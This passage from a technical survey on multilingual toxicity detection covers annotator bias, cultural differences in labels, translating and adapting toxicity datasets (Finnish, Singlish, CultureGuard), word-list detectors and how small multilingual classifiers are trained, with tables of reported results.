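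The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts (correlation −0.57). People who thought hate speech was harmful found these posts more racist (0.53). People with higher racist-belief scores also rated posts in African-American English as more racist, but only very slightly (0.09). Racist beliefs could account for about a third of the variation in ratings of the anti-Black posts, but less than 1% for the posts in African-American English.

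In a second study, 173 annotators rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Conservative annotators tended to rate posts in African-American English as more offensive and more racist. The link between conservatism and racism ratings was more than twice as strong for posts containing a reclaimed slur, a word that members of a group have adopted for themselves. In the first study, Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the dialect posts, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

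The findings support the idea that annotators' beliefs affect labels, but they do not fully explain why classifiers flag African-American English too often. The choice of texts could also contribute. If a keyword search collects many posts in the dialect that contain slurs, a classifier may learn to associate the dialect with abuse. Hartmann and colleagues report that later studies also found that Perspective API flagged reclaimed slurs too often. Without records of the annotators, guidelines and texts, outsiders cannot tell which of these caused the errors.

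In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. Young adults, people who identified as LGBTQ+ and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic.

Text in one language may also need different annotators for different countries. Tonneau and colleagues used separate teams for English tweets from India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States, and 1.7% of the Indian tweets were hateful, compared with 0.2% of the Kenyan ones. Differences between the teams may explain some of this gap, but the content also differed. Religious hatred made up 41% of the Indian hate speech and none of the Kenyan. Some Indian tweets attacked people for their caste, and an American annotator could easily miss such an insult even in clear English.

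### Proposed remedies

Reminding annotators about dialect is inexpensive, and in the 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, such instructions reduced racial bias but did not eliminate it. Researchers have also found bias against African-American English in some datasets that used detailed definitions.

Another approach is to ask members of a targeted group to label comments about that group, as Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) propose in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* These annotators are more likely to recognise a coded insult or a reclaimed word. But the 2021 results suggest that choosing annotators by race alone would not solve the dialect problem. Sap and colleagues recommend including people who speak African-American English, or who understand that its typical words are not toxic in themselves. This selects annotators for their knowledge of the dialect, which people outside the group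 can also have.

A third approach is to fit the system to each user instead of looking for one correct label. Kumar and colleagues favour this for classifiers. In *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026), Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues tested seven ways of adjusting a chatbot's replies to a user's sensitivity without retraining it. All seven reduced the difference between the replies' toxicity scores and those of replies the user had preferred, by 28% to 47%. But the method with the largest reduction was among the least personal, because it worked partly by making replies milder for everyone. The researchers also inferred users' sensitivities from Perspective API's scores, so any bias in that classifier would affect those estimates.

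Personalisation is reasonable for deciding how much swearing someone wants to read, but less useful when the abuse is about somebody else. A user's high tolerance for racist jokes does not justify a chatbot writing them, so a safeguard still needs some rules that apply to everyone. For those rules, the evidence favours detailed guidelines on how to treat dialect and reclaimed slurs, written and applied with the help of people who speak the dialect. Keeping the individual labels and information about the annotators would let others check for remaining bias.

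### Native-speaker labels in 28 languages

The RTP-LX dataset has about 1,100 prompts per language, most of them adapted from English. Native speakers also contributed hard-to-translate prompts that touch on local sensitivities without using swear words. A question about the role of a monarch, for example, can lead to replies that offend Thai readers.

Three professional annotators labelled the texts in each language. They rated overall toxicity from 1 to 5 and seven specific harms from 1 to 3, including insults, violence, identity attacks and microaggressions (subtle slights, such as "where are you really from?"). They could take a test and ask questions before starting. De Wynter and colleagues also gave them a common set of values, but told them to use their own judgement first and consult the values only when in doubt. The method is therefore partly prescriptive and partly descriptive.

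The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement between ratings of 1 and 3 as worse than one between 1 and 2. It averaged 0.62, which they describe as substantial. This is agreement between annotators within a language, so it does not show whether speakers of different languages would give the same prompt the same rating.

Corresponding texts in different languages often receive different toxicity ratings. *XDecideBench* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) compared the English labels for 200 RTP-LX texts with the labels for the corresponding texts in 37 other languages and regional varieties. The toxicity rating differed in 54% of the 7,400 pairs, and by at least two points in 17%. Exact agreement with English ranged from 23% for Slovak to 58% for Brazilian Portuguese. On average, annotators for the other languages and varieties gave lower toxicity ratings than the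 English annotators.

This is a reason not to copy English labels onto translated text, but it does not show that cultures differ by that much. Adapting a prompt can change how harsh it is. Because each language has only three annotators, one unusually strict team could shift all the ratings for that language. A five-point scale also leaves more room for small disagreements than a yes-or-no label. Researchers would need several independent teams per language to separate these causes.

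### Language models as annotators

Language models can label text much faster than people and in many more languages. De Wynter and colleagues tested ten models on RTP-LX in 2024 and found that the models' ranking depended on how agreement with human labels was measured. Llama Guard, an early guard model, matched the human labels exactly more often than the other language models, but came second to last on weighted kappa. Most of the prompts were harmful, so a model could match many labels by giving the same answer almost every time.

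GPT-4 Turbo came closest to the human annotators, with a weighted kappa 0.22 below theirs. The models recognised violence, sexual content and insults fairly well, but they missed microaggressions and often chose the highest or lowest rating instead of the middle one. Agreement was lower in languages with less online text. The smallest model, Gemma 2B, labelled up to 40% of harmless texts as harmful.

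Later models have done better on some tasks. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025), which covers the rewriting of toxic text in nine languages, found that GPT-4.1-mini's toxicity judgements tracked human ones well in every language. Chinese was the only language in which a specialised classifier beat all the language models. In the AfriGuard study, people also mostly agreed with the language model that judged the chatbots' replies.

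RTP-LX's finer ratings remain difficult even for 2026 models. Šuppa and Kopčan tested 11 models that return a probability for each possible answer. On their scale, 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 matches a guess based on how often the local annotators used each rating. The best model scored 0.07, and seven scored below zero. The guess is hard to beat because it uses the actual frequencies, which the models did not know. A model that put texts in roughly the right order could still score badly if it was stricter than the local annotators.

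These results are compatible because judging whether a text is harmful is easier than predicting whether Slovak speakers will rate it 3 or 4. Language models are most useful for clear cases and for a first pass through large amounts of text. People who know the language still need to label subtle and local cases, as well as a random sample of the rest to catch the model's confident errors. Dan and colleagues warn that models often rely on ideas about safety learned in alignment training, which may not fit local norms. A classifier trained on such a model's labels may make the same mistakes.

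### Harm to annotators

Reading abuse for hours can harm the people who label it. Sap and colleagues note that content moderation can cause significant psychological harm, but that fully automating it has serious risks. The RTP-LX researchers paid annotators between $10 and $46.50 an hour, depending on place and seniority. They asked annotators to take breaks and put their own well-being first, but do not report whether this was enough.

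Some researchers avoid human annotators for this reason. *PARIKSHA* (2024) cited ethical concerns and used a language model and a list of banned words to assess replies to toxic Hindi prompts, although people rated many of the models' other outputs. This spared the annotators but left no human labels to show what the model and the list had missed in Hindi.

The way researchers choose texts also affects how much toxic material annotators read. At the rate Tonneau and colleagues found, an annotator would see about 7 hateful posts in a random sample of 1,000, whereas most of the prompts in RTP-LX are toxic. Asking members of targeted groups to label attacks on their own group may improve the labels, but it gives the most distressing work to the people most likely to be hurt by it. In small language communities, few annotators are available, so each has to read more toxic text.

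## Translating and adapting toxicity datasets

Labelling abuse from scratch in every language takes time and money and exposes more annotators to distressing text. Many researchers therefore use a method called translate-train, in which they translate a dataset that people have already labelled into the target language, copy each label to the translation, have speakers check a sample, and train a classifier on the result. If English annotators marked "Only an idiot would park like that" as toxic, the Finnish version gets the same label, usually without a Finnish speaker reading it.

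Machine translation is cheap, but checking it costs much more. In *Toxicity Detection in Finnish Using Machine Translation* (2023), Eskelinen, Silvala and colleagues translated 223,549 English comments for under $100, or less than a twentieth of a cent each. *All Languages Matter* (2023) describes XSafety, a set of prompts for testing chatbots in ten languages. Professional translators proofread its machine translations twice for $3,000, or about 12 cents per translated prompt. More than 99% of a random sample then passed inspection, which is good evidence that the translations were accurate, but the researchers warned that an accurate translation may not describe something harmful in the other culture.

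A label copied from a source sentence can be wrong for its translation. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) distinguishes deleted toxicity, where the translation contains fewer toxic items than the source, from added toxicity, where it contains more. Deletion can leave a harmless sentence labelled "toxic", so a classifier may learn to flag ordinary text, while addition can leave an abusive sentence labelled "harmless", so the classifier may learn to let similar abuse through.

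### How copied labels go wrong

Some translations are milder than the original. English annotators had labelled the comment "You little son of a bitch" severely toxic, but the Finnish translation is less harsh, and people can even use it affectionately. The classifier trained on the translations did not mark it as severely toxic. The test counted this as an error because the label was copied from the English, although the classifier's answer probably fits the Finnish better.

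Slang may have no equivalent in the target language. Singlish borrows many rude words from Hokkien and Malay, and Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Lost in Localization* that these often have no direct counterpart in Tamil. A translator then has to explain the word, choose a milder one, or substitute a different insult of similar force. Substituting an insult is an example of transcreation, which means rewriting a text for another language and culture so that it keeps its force as well as its meaning.

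Safety measures in translation software can also interfere with translating toxic text. Chua and colleagues report that most standard translation models either sanitise toxic text or mistranslate regional slang. Some language models refuse to translate toxic text. Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) chose Google Translate for *CultureGuard* partly because it did not refuse harmful samples. Refusals are easier to spot than softened insults, but if developers drop the refused texts, the translated dataset may lose its most abusive examples.

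Even a perfectly translated text can have the wrong label or little relevance in the target country. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a request for another joke about Jews, which is still offensive in Hindi but does little to help a classifier detect the abuse that is common in India. Categories also depend on local rules. In their guidelines for Singapore, Chua and colleagues class derogatory remarks about sexuality as insults, not hate, because sexuality is not among the protected traits they took from the country's constitution and employment guidelines. A "hate speech" label copied from an American dataset would be wrong for such remarks.

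### Translating toxic text into another language and back

One experiment seems to show that toxicity rarely survives translation. In *A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations*, Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024) present DetoxLLM, a system that rewrites toxic text in neutral language. To find out whether they could translate its training data, they used Meta's NLLB model to translate 1,000 pairs of toxic and harmless English texts into eight languages and back. They then ran an English classifier on the results and measured how close each text's meaning was to the original, with higher scores meaning closer.

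| Language | Toxic texts still classified as toxic | Similarity, toxic texts | Similarity, harmless texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 59.8% | 77.0 | 84.0 |
| Spanish | 49.1% | 67.3 | 75.9 |
| Russian | 47.7% | 67.8 | 77.4 |
| Arabic | 38.3% | 61.5 | 73.5 |
| Chinese | 27.1% | 55.7 | 68.1 |
| Ukrainian | 26.7% | 59.1 | 69.4 |
| German | 26.2% | 50.0 | 55.6 |
| Amharic | 21.7% | 62.1 | 71.1 |

Khondaker and colleagues concluded that toxicity does not carry over in translation and that developers should generate new data in each language. Their figures do not support so strong a conclusion, because the researchers do not report how many of the toxic texts the classifier flagged before translation. If it had flagged only 80% of the originals, the Hindi result would mean a loss of 25% rather than 40%.

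The texts also went through two translations, while translate-train needs only one. If each translation preserved toxicity in 70% of the toxic texts, 49% would remain toxic after both, close to the Spanish result. The classifier may also have missed some insults that survived in unusual wording. Speakers of the eight languages could have judged the texts after the first translation, making the second translation and the English classifier unnecessary.

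General translation errors explain part of the loss, since harmless texts changed too, especially in German. But the toxic texts changed more in every language, by 6 to 12 points, so abusive text does seem harder to translate.

Eskelinen and colleagues also translated their data back into English, using the commercial service DeepL, and got a much better result. A classifier trained on the twice-translated comments had an F1 of 0.67 on the original English ones, compared with 0.69 for a classifier trained on the originals. The different translator may explain some of the contrast with DetoxLLM, but the tests also measured different things. A classifier can still learn from softened insults if they still differ from harmless comments.

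Paired data also suggests that a single translation can remove toxicity. In *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, Dang and D'Elia (2025) started with 3,600 human-written pairs of toxic and neutral sentences in nine languages and machine-translated them into six more. They then added model-written pairs and cleaned the whole collection. Cleaning removed about a third of the pairs in the six extra languages, but only 1% in the original nine. One rule discarded pairs whose sentences were identical or nearly so, which can happen when a translator drops the insult. Other rules removed pairs for different faults, so lost insults explain only some of the difference.

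### Toxicity that translation adds

Translation can also make a harmless sentence abusive. In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) translated 472,991 English sentences into 164 languages with NLLB. The sentences combine templates with terms for groups of people, as in "I am a disabled parent." A word-list detector found nothing toxic in the English, so they counted any listed word in a translation as added toxicity. The rate of added toxicity ranged from 0% to 5% across languages and was below 1% in all but 13.

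The maximum is 5% partly because the researchers excluded languages with higher rates, whose word lists they judged faulty. Even a 1% rate would produce about 2,000 abusive sentences labelled "harmless" if applied to the roughly 199,000 harmless comments in the data that Eskelinen and colleagues used. Ordinary comments may well have a lower rate than these templates, which mention the kinds of people that insults often target.

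Some of the toxic words added in translation were mistranslations, such as a Catalan word for "bastard" in place of "gangly". Others were hallucinations, which correspond to nothing in the source. For example, the French translation of "I love being chubby" gained a vulgar sexual term. Apart from nonsense words, which the researchers included on purpose, terms for sexual orientation had the highest rate of added toxicity, at 1.5%. Abuse of gay people could therefore be labeled "harmless" in a translated dataset.

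The rate of added toxicity did not clearly correlate with translation quality (correlation −0.06, 95% confidence interval −0.23 to 0.12). The quality scores came from a different set of sentences, which may have hidden a weak relationship. Still, a good general quality score does not guarantee that a translator rarely adds toxicity.

### Toxicity word lists

The detector in that study used lists from *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the project that produced NLLB. The lists, which human translators created for 200 languages, cover profanity, common insults, hate terms, pornographic terms and words for some body parts. The basic detector flags any sentence that contains at least one listed item. The item must have a space, punctuation or the edge of the sentence on either side, so "assistant" does not match the rude word inside it. Other versions require more items, or check whether the toxic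 items in a translation match those in the source.

With a wordlist, anyone can see which word caused a flag, and adding a language requires only a new list. In a human check of eight languages, Costa-jussà and colleagues found false positive rates below 1% in five, and false negative rates below 3% in all eight. But those results came from short template sentences. Wordlists miss implicit toxicity and, as *ReSeTOX* (2023) points out, include words that are rude only in some contexts. They also need clear boundaries between words. Costa-jussà and colleagues left out 27 languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Thai, because splitting the text at non-word characters did not separate the words well enough.

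Most of the 200 languages had no labelled data, which made the lists necessary but also hard to test. The NLLB researchers therefore used their own model to translate Jigsaw's English comments and tested the lists on the translations. They acknowledged that translation can change how toxic a comment is. If translation softened an insult so much that no toxic word remained, a list that didn't flag it would still be scored as having missed it.

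Trained classifiers have since replaced the lists for some purposes. *Seamless* (2023) reports that, on transcribed speech, the MuTox classifier improved recall by almost 30% over the word lists at a fixed precision. *Omnilingual MT* extends the same approach to 1,600 languages with the OmniTOX classifier.

### A Finnish classifier from translated comments

Eskelinen and colleagues tested translate-train on a Jigsaw dataset of comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. About 11% of the comments have at least one of six labels: toxicity, severe toxicity, threat, obscenity, insult and identity attack. They translated both the training and test comments with DeepL, and again with the open translator Opus-MT. They trained three encoders: BERT for English, FinBERT for Finnish, and the multilingual XLM-R. The scores below pool all six labels.

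| Encoder | Training comments | Test comments | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | English | English | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| FinBERT | Finnish (DeepL) | Finnish (DeepL) | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| FinBERT | Finnish (Opus-MT) | Finnish (Opus-MT) | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| XLM-R | Finnish (DeepL) | Finnish (DeepL) | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| XLM-R | English | Finnish (DeepL) | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

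Moving from English to translated Finnish lowered F1 by only 0.03, and the choice of translator made little difference. The last row shows zero-shot transfer, in which XLM-R was trained without labelled Finnish. Its precision was slightly higher than that of the other Finnish classifiers, but it missed nearly half the labels. Training XLM-R on the English and Finnish versions together gave an F1 of 0.65, no better than training on the translations alone.

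These results are weak evidence of how well the classifier handles Finnish as Finns write it, because the same translator produced the training and test comments. The researchers therefore built a second test set from Suomi24, Finland's largest discussion forum. They used an earlier version of their classifier to score 945,867 forum comments for each of the six labels. For each label, they sorted the comments into ten bands by score and took 50 from every band, for a total of 3,000.

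Three native speakers labelled the comments. On average, all three gave the same answer for only about 63% of them, and discussing the guidelines barely changed that. The final set contains the 2,260 comments on which they agreed, either from the start or after discussion.

On this set, FinBERT trained on the DeepL translations had an F1 of 0.58, compared with 0.45 for XLM-R trained on English. Taking equal numbers from each band made the test unusually hard because it overrepresented borderline comments, while most forum comments have scores near 0 or 1. When the researchers weighted the bands by their actual size, FinBERT's F1 rose to 0.67, about the same as on the translated test. Leaving out comments that the annotators could not settle probably made the test easier, so even the weighted score may be somewhat high.

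Performance also varied widely between labels, which the average does not show. In the unweighted results, F1 was 0.72 for obscenity and 0.69 for toxicity. Recall for identity attacks, the label closest to hate speech, was only 0.32, so the classifier missed about two-thirds of them. It flagged the question "Are you possibly gay?" as toxic, which the researchers attribute to a learned association between the word "gay" and abuse.

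A later thesis, *Machine Translation and Toxicity Detection in Finnish*, combined several translated datasets and produced a better model than the 2023 one. The new model still flagged some harmless comments, and the thesis recommends using it to help moderators rather than replace them.

### Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil

A dataset can also start with local text and use translation only to add neighbouring languages. Chua and colleagues did this in three stages for RabakBench, a test of safety classifiers for Singapore.

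In the first stage, they collected Singlish comments from web forums and rewrote some as requests to a chatbot. To find harder examples, they had one language model write texts that might fool five existing classifiers, while a second suggested improvements. They looked for both harmful texts that the classifiers missed and harmless texts that the classifiers flagged. A human reviewer removed examples that made no sense or did not fit local usage. This stage produced 1,341 texts.

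The second stage labelled each text for hate, insults, sexual content, physical violence, self-harm and other misconduct. Six people fluent in Singlish labelled 50 texts, and the researchers compared their labels with those of six language models. For each text, the researchers set one person aside and checked whether the model matched the other five at least as well as that person did. The best three models overall then labelled the whole dataset by majority vote. Their agreement with the human consensus, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.68 and 0.72.

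Fifty texts is a small sample for checking six categories, and the labelling instructions were not always consistent with the researchers' account of Singlish. According to the paper, Singlish speakers commonly express frustration by talking of jumping onto the train tracks, and many classifiers wrongly treat this as a serious risk of self-harm. Yet the instructions for the labelling models include a sentence of this kind, about failing exams, as an example of suicidal thoughts.

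In the third stage, the researchers translated the texts into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Language professionals first agreed on 20 example translations per language over three rounds, in which they chose between machine versions and wrote their own. For Malay, they kept only two of the machine versions, mostly because they preferred colloquial spellings that matched the tone of the Singlish. The researchers then included the most relevant of these examples in the instructions to GPT-4o mini, told it not to soften anything, and had it translate the full dataset.

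They checked the translations by having GPT-4o mini translate each text back into Singlish and comparing its meaning with the original. People also rated 200 translations per language from 1 to 5.

| Language | Similarity after translating back | Rating of machine translations | Rating of the experts' 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 77.1 | 3.83 | 4.07 |
| Malay | 80.1 | 4.09 | 4.08 |
| Tamil | 80.5 | 2.49 | 3.30 |

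Tamil scored highest on the automatic check but lowest with human readers, so translating back can hide problems as well as exaggerate them. The same model translated in both directions, and it may have recovered the original meaning from Tamil that a native speaker would find wrong or unnatural. Only two people rated the Tamil, and their low score for the experts' examples suggests that they were strict, but the machine translations still scored well below those examples.

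The researchers copied the Singlish labels to all the translations, for a total of 5,364 texts. Many of the 13 safety classifiers they tested did worst in Tamil, and poor translations may be part of the reason. As a baseline, a system that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 87%, because 76.6% of the texts are labelled unsafe. No classifier's average was that high.

### Adapting examples before translating them

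CultureGuard automates cultural adaptation. Joshi and colleagues, who work at the chipmaker Nvidia, began with an English safety dataset and produced 386,661 examples in nine languages, including English. Their process has four steps:

1. A language model separates examples tied to a particular culture from general ones, such as a question about how to rob a house.
2. A second model rewrites the culture-specific examples, still in English, for the target culture. It changes names, places, festivals and so on, but is supposed to keep the intent and the level of harm. In the version for India, for instance, the request for a joke about Jews asks for one about Sikhs instead. Four other models then label the rewritten text, and the example stays only if their majority label matches the original one.
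3. Google Translate translates the examples into the target language.
4. Google Translate's output goes back into English, and an English guard model labels both the original and the returned text. The example stays only if the two labels match. Another model rates the quality of the translation, and the process drops those with low ratings.

The label checks catch many errors, but they also limit what the dataset can contain. If a harmless English remark becomes offensive when adapted for Thailand, its new label will not match the old one. The process will then discard it, even though a classifier could learn from such examples how Thai norms differ. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed categories and English rewriting may miss harms specific to one culture. Some rewrites were superficial or left the text unchanged, and GPT-4o gave the adaptations an average of 3.74 out of 5.

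The researchers trained versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model to measure the effect of each step. The table shows F1 for harmful texts, averaged over nine languages. The first column of scores covers eight tests of prompts and replies, and the second covers RTP-LX, the test closest to toxicity detection alone.

| Training data | All tests | RTP-LX |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 64.2 | 66.5 |
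| Translated and filtered | 81.7 | 90.4 |
| With cultural adaptation | 82.8 | 89.9 |
| With synthetic jailbreaks as well | 83.1 | 90.0 |
| With further quality filtering | 84.2 | 91.5 |

Ordinary translation accounts for most of the improvement. Cultural adaptation added 1.1 points on average, some of which could be chance variation between training runs. Scores rose by 3.0 points on XSafety, a translated test, and by 1.1 on Aya Red-teaming, whose prompts people wrote directly in each language. They fell by 0.5 on RTP-LX, which native speakers labeled. If adaptation had taught the model much about local abuse, the larger gains should have come on Aya Red-teaming and RTP-LX.

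Adding synthetic jailbreaks, which are model-written attempts to get around a chatbot's safeguards, raised the overall score by only 0.3 points, but it raised F1 on a separate test of jailbreak prompts from 88.5 to 91.5. Generated data seems most useful when developers know which kind of example is missing.

### Cost and quality of the four approaches

The studies report costs unevenly, and their scores come from different tests, so the table below is only a rough guide.

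| Approach | Reported cost or labour | Measured quality |
|---|---|---|
| Literal translation | Under $100 for 223,549 Finnish comments | F1 of 0.66 on translated comments; 0.58 on native ones, or 0.67 when weighted |
| Automatic transcreation (CultureGuard) | Several language models, no human annotators | 1.1 points better than translation on average, 0.5 worse on RTP-LX |
| Synthetic data (CultureGuard's jailbreaks) | About 10,000 English examples, written and labelled by models | 0.3 points better on average, 3.0 better on jailbreak prompts |
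| Native collection (Suomi24) | Three speakers labelling 3,000 comments | Used for testing only; about 63% unanimous agreement |

None of these studies compared a model trained on translated examples with one trained on the same number of native examples, so the gain from native training data is unknown. The main argument for collecting native data is its coverage. As *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) notes, translated test sets inherit the range of harms in their English source. Even a well-translated set will lack insults that English speakers never use.

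Several recent projects get local content without writing everything by hand. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) used prompts from local people to generate safety rules and conversations in English, then translated them into ten African languages. Reviewers checked a subset and discarded faulty translations. *BabelSafe* (2026) took its categories from 17 regional regulatory sources and used them to build 31,000 training and 20,000 test examples for 13 languages and regional varieties. The categories therefore reflect local law, but legal texts are unlikely to include recent insults.

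For a team with a small budget, translation is the best source of bulk training data, since threats and common insults exist in every language. If speakers of the target language read 3,000 of 200,000 translated comments, they would check only 1.5% of them and would not learn what the source dataset lacks. A few hundred should be enough to show whether the translator regularly softens or adds abuse. The speakers would do better to spend their remaining hours collecting and labelling local texts, and to keep some of those texts out of the training data for testing.

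## Training small multilingual classifiers

A team with a few thousand labelled texts per language can train a toxicity classifier on a single graphics processor. The team usually starts from an encoder pretrained on a large amount of ordinary text, so the model only has to learn the difference between toxic and harmless text from the labelled examples.

### One sentence through an encoder

A tokeniser first splits a comment such as "Only an idiot would park like that" into subwords, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. It usually keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into several pieces, so "idiot" might become "idi" and "ot". The encoder then looks up a vector for each piece. In multilingual DistilBERT, a small encoder, each vector has 768 numbers.

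At this stage "park" has the same vector whether it refers to a garden or to parking a car. Each of DistilBERT's six layers then mixes information from the other pieces into each vector, producing contextual vectors. The classifier needs one vector for the whole text, so it either averages them or uses the vector of a special marker at the start.

A linear layer multiplies each number in that vector by a learned weight and adds up the results, plus a constant:

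z = w · h + b

Here h is the text's vector, w holds the weights and b is the constant. Since z can be any number, the sigmoid function converts it to a score between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a z of 2.94 gives 0.95.

During training, a loss function measures how far the score is from the human label y, which is 1 for toxic and 0 for harmless. The usual choice is binary cross-entropy:

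loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Suppose the comment scores 0.95. If annotators labelled it toxic, the loss is −ln 0.95, or 0.05. If they labelled it harmless, the loss is −ln 0.05, or 3.00, which is nearly 60 times as much. Training then changes the weights to reduce the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to z is p − y, so it is 19 times as large when the classifier is wrong (0.95 against 0.05 in size). The gradient is just as large when the "harmless" label is itself a mistake, which is why the wrong labels that come with some translations can do damage.

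### Many languages in one encoder

XLM-R, a popular multilingual encoder, was trained on 2.5 terabytes of web text in 100 languages, according to *Cross-lingual Inductive Transfer to Detect Offensive Language* (2020). It was trained to fill in hidden words. The languages share one vocabulary and one set of layers, and translations tend to get similar vectors, so one linear layer can classify text in many languages. Using a single classifier also avoids having to identify the language first, which is difficult for short or mixed-language comments.

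Languages in a multilingual model compete for the same parameters. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), the paper that introduced XLM-R, calls this the "curse of multilinguality". Adding similar languages with more text helps a low-resource language at first, but beyond some point each further language makes the model worse at all of them. With enough additional parameters, a 30-language model matched a 7-language one, but small classifiers have few parameters to spare.

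### Where subword splitting fails

A misspelling can cause a model to split a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. In an example from *TokSuite* (2025), the multilingual encoder mBERT keeps "doctor" whole but splits "doctro" into "doc" and "tro". People also misspell insults on purpose to get them past filters. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) found that a fine-tuned classifier made more mistakes on text disguised with added symbols and emoji than on text with words respelled by sound.

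Tokenisers also split some scripts much more finely than others. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports that the language model Qwen2.5 needs an average of 1.07 tokens in Chinese, 5.16 in Amharic and 8.19 in Telugu for the equivalent of one English word. A classifier that split Telugu that finely and had a limit of 128 tokens would cut off a comment after the equivalent of about 16 English words.

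Large models can still perform well when text is split into tokens in unusual ways. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model lost only 2 to 4 points on two Chinese tests when the text was split character by character. It is less certain that a small encoder would be as robust.

Transliteration is also a problem, because many people type Hindi, Urdu or Arabic in Latin letters, often without a standard spelling. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) found little overlap between a model's representations of a language in its own script and in Latin letters, even in models that could translate both. *PolyRoute* (2026), which tested classifiers on routing requests rather than on toxicity, included 156 romanised or code-mixed texts. A multilingual classifier got 79.5% of them right, and did worst on Arabizi (Arabic written in Latin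 letters and digits), at 73%. Fine-tuning raised its overall accuracy on these texts to 96.2%. A fine-tuned model with an English base also reached 96.2%, but only 73.6% on native scripts, so romanised or code-mixed text and native-script text need separate tests.

*'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) found language models more consistent on Urdu in Latin letters than in its usual script, perhaps because romanised Urdu shares more subword tokens with English. Latin letters therefore do not always make detection harder, although the study compared only one dataset for each script.

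One remedy for romanised text is to convert it back to its native script before classifying it. *A Two-Way Street* (2026), a survey of code-mixing research, cites an experiment on detecting sentiment in Arabizi (romanised Arabic). Automatic conversion gave an F1 of 76%, and conversion by hand gave 78%. Another remedy is to romanise all text. In *One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (2026), encoders pretrained on romanised text scored about 1% lower on average than those pretrained on native scripts, and the gap varied slightly with the conversion tool.

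### Reading bytes instead of subwords

In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) removed the fixed vocabulary. Their classifier reads bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character takes three. Misspelling "idiot" as "idoit" changes only two of the word's five bytes.

Single bytes carry little meaning, so the model learns to group them:

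1. It looks up a vector for each byte.
2. At every position, it forms candidate blocks of one, two, three and four bytes, each with a single vector.
3. A small scoring layer rates the candidates, and a softmax function turns the ratings into weights that add up to 1.
4. The model adds the candidates together in proportion to their weights.
5. It averages neighbouring positions, which halves the length of the sequence, and passes the result to ordinary encoder layers.

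The scoring layer is part of the network, so the grouping, unlike a fixed vocabulary, can adapt when developers train the classifier on new slang or emoji.

Lees and colleagues pretrained the model on equal parts web text and online comments. They then fine-tuned it on 38 million labelled records from Perspective API's traffic, which were mostly English and included translations. The table compares AUC for two sizes of the byte model and two subword models fine-tuned the same way.

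| Model | Parameters | Average of 12 languages | English | Code-mixed comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, customised for comments | 235 million | 0.840 | 0.982 | 0.811 |
| mT5 base | 278 million | 0.906 | 0.973 | 0.873 |
| Byte model, small | 102 million | 0.910 | 0.977 | 0.876 |
| Byte model, large | 268 million | 0.919 | 0.977 | 0.902 |

The small byte model slightly outscored a subword model more than twice its size, but this may be due to its pretraining data rather than its use of bytes. The byte model was pretrained on both comments and web text, while the customised mBERT was pretrained on comments and mT5 on web text.

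A test with disguised text is better evidence. The researchers replaced up to half the letters in English comments with lookalike characters. Every model got worse, but the byte model beat the others at every level of disguise. Fine-tuning on comments with 30% of the letters changed fully restored the byte model's performance, but not that of a small mT5.

Representing text as bytes makes sequences longer. The researchers used a limit of 512 bytes in pretraining, which allows 512 English letters but only about 170 Chinese characters. The design also doesn't remove bias in the training data. For some Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual", harmless sentences containing the word received higher toxicity scores than toxic sentences without it at least half the time.

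Jigsaw put the larger model into service for ten languages in December 2021, with a median response time of about 200 milliseconds.

### Open classifiers and a recipe

Perspective API's users will get no direct help moving to another tool when it closes, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. They can turn to open classifiers. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) lists several of these with their training data. Detoxify is a family of classifiers that Hanu released in 2020, and TextDetox is a series of competitions in rewriting toxic text.

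| Classifier | Encoder | Labelled data | Languages listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify, English | BERT | Jigsaw | English |
| Detoxify, multilingual | XLM-R | Jigsaw Multilingual | English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Turkish |
| TextDetox | XLM-R | TextDetox 2024 | Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Hindi, Russian, Spanish, Ukrainian |
| Multilingual DistilBERT | DistilBERT | Jigsaw | 102 languages |

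The 102 languages in the last row are the ones the encoder was pretrained on. The classifier's training data had no labelled examples for most of them.

A team that needs other languages or categories can train its own. Lai-Lopez, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025*, give a complete recipe, which they used for a classifier that checks rewritten comments:

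- **Encoder:** multilingual DistilBERT, with about 135 million parameters, followed by a linear layer and a sigmoid.
- **Data:** the TextDetox toxicity dataset in 15 languages, including Amharic, Tatar and Hinglish (mixed Hindi and English). Most of the nine original languages have 5,000 sentences each, with toxic and harmless ones roughly balanced.
- **Split:** 90% for training and 10% for checking progress.
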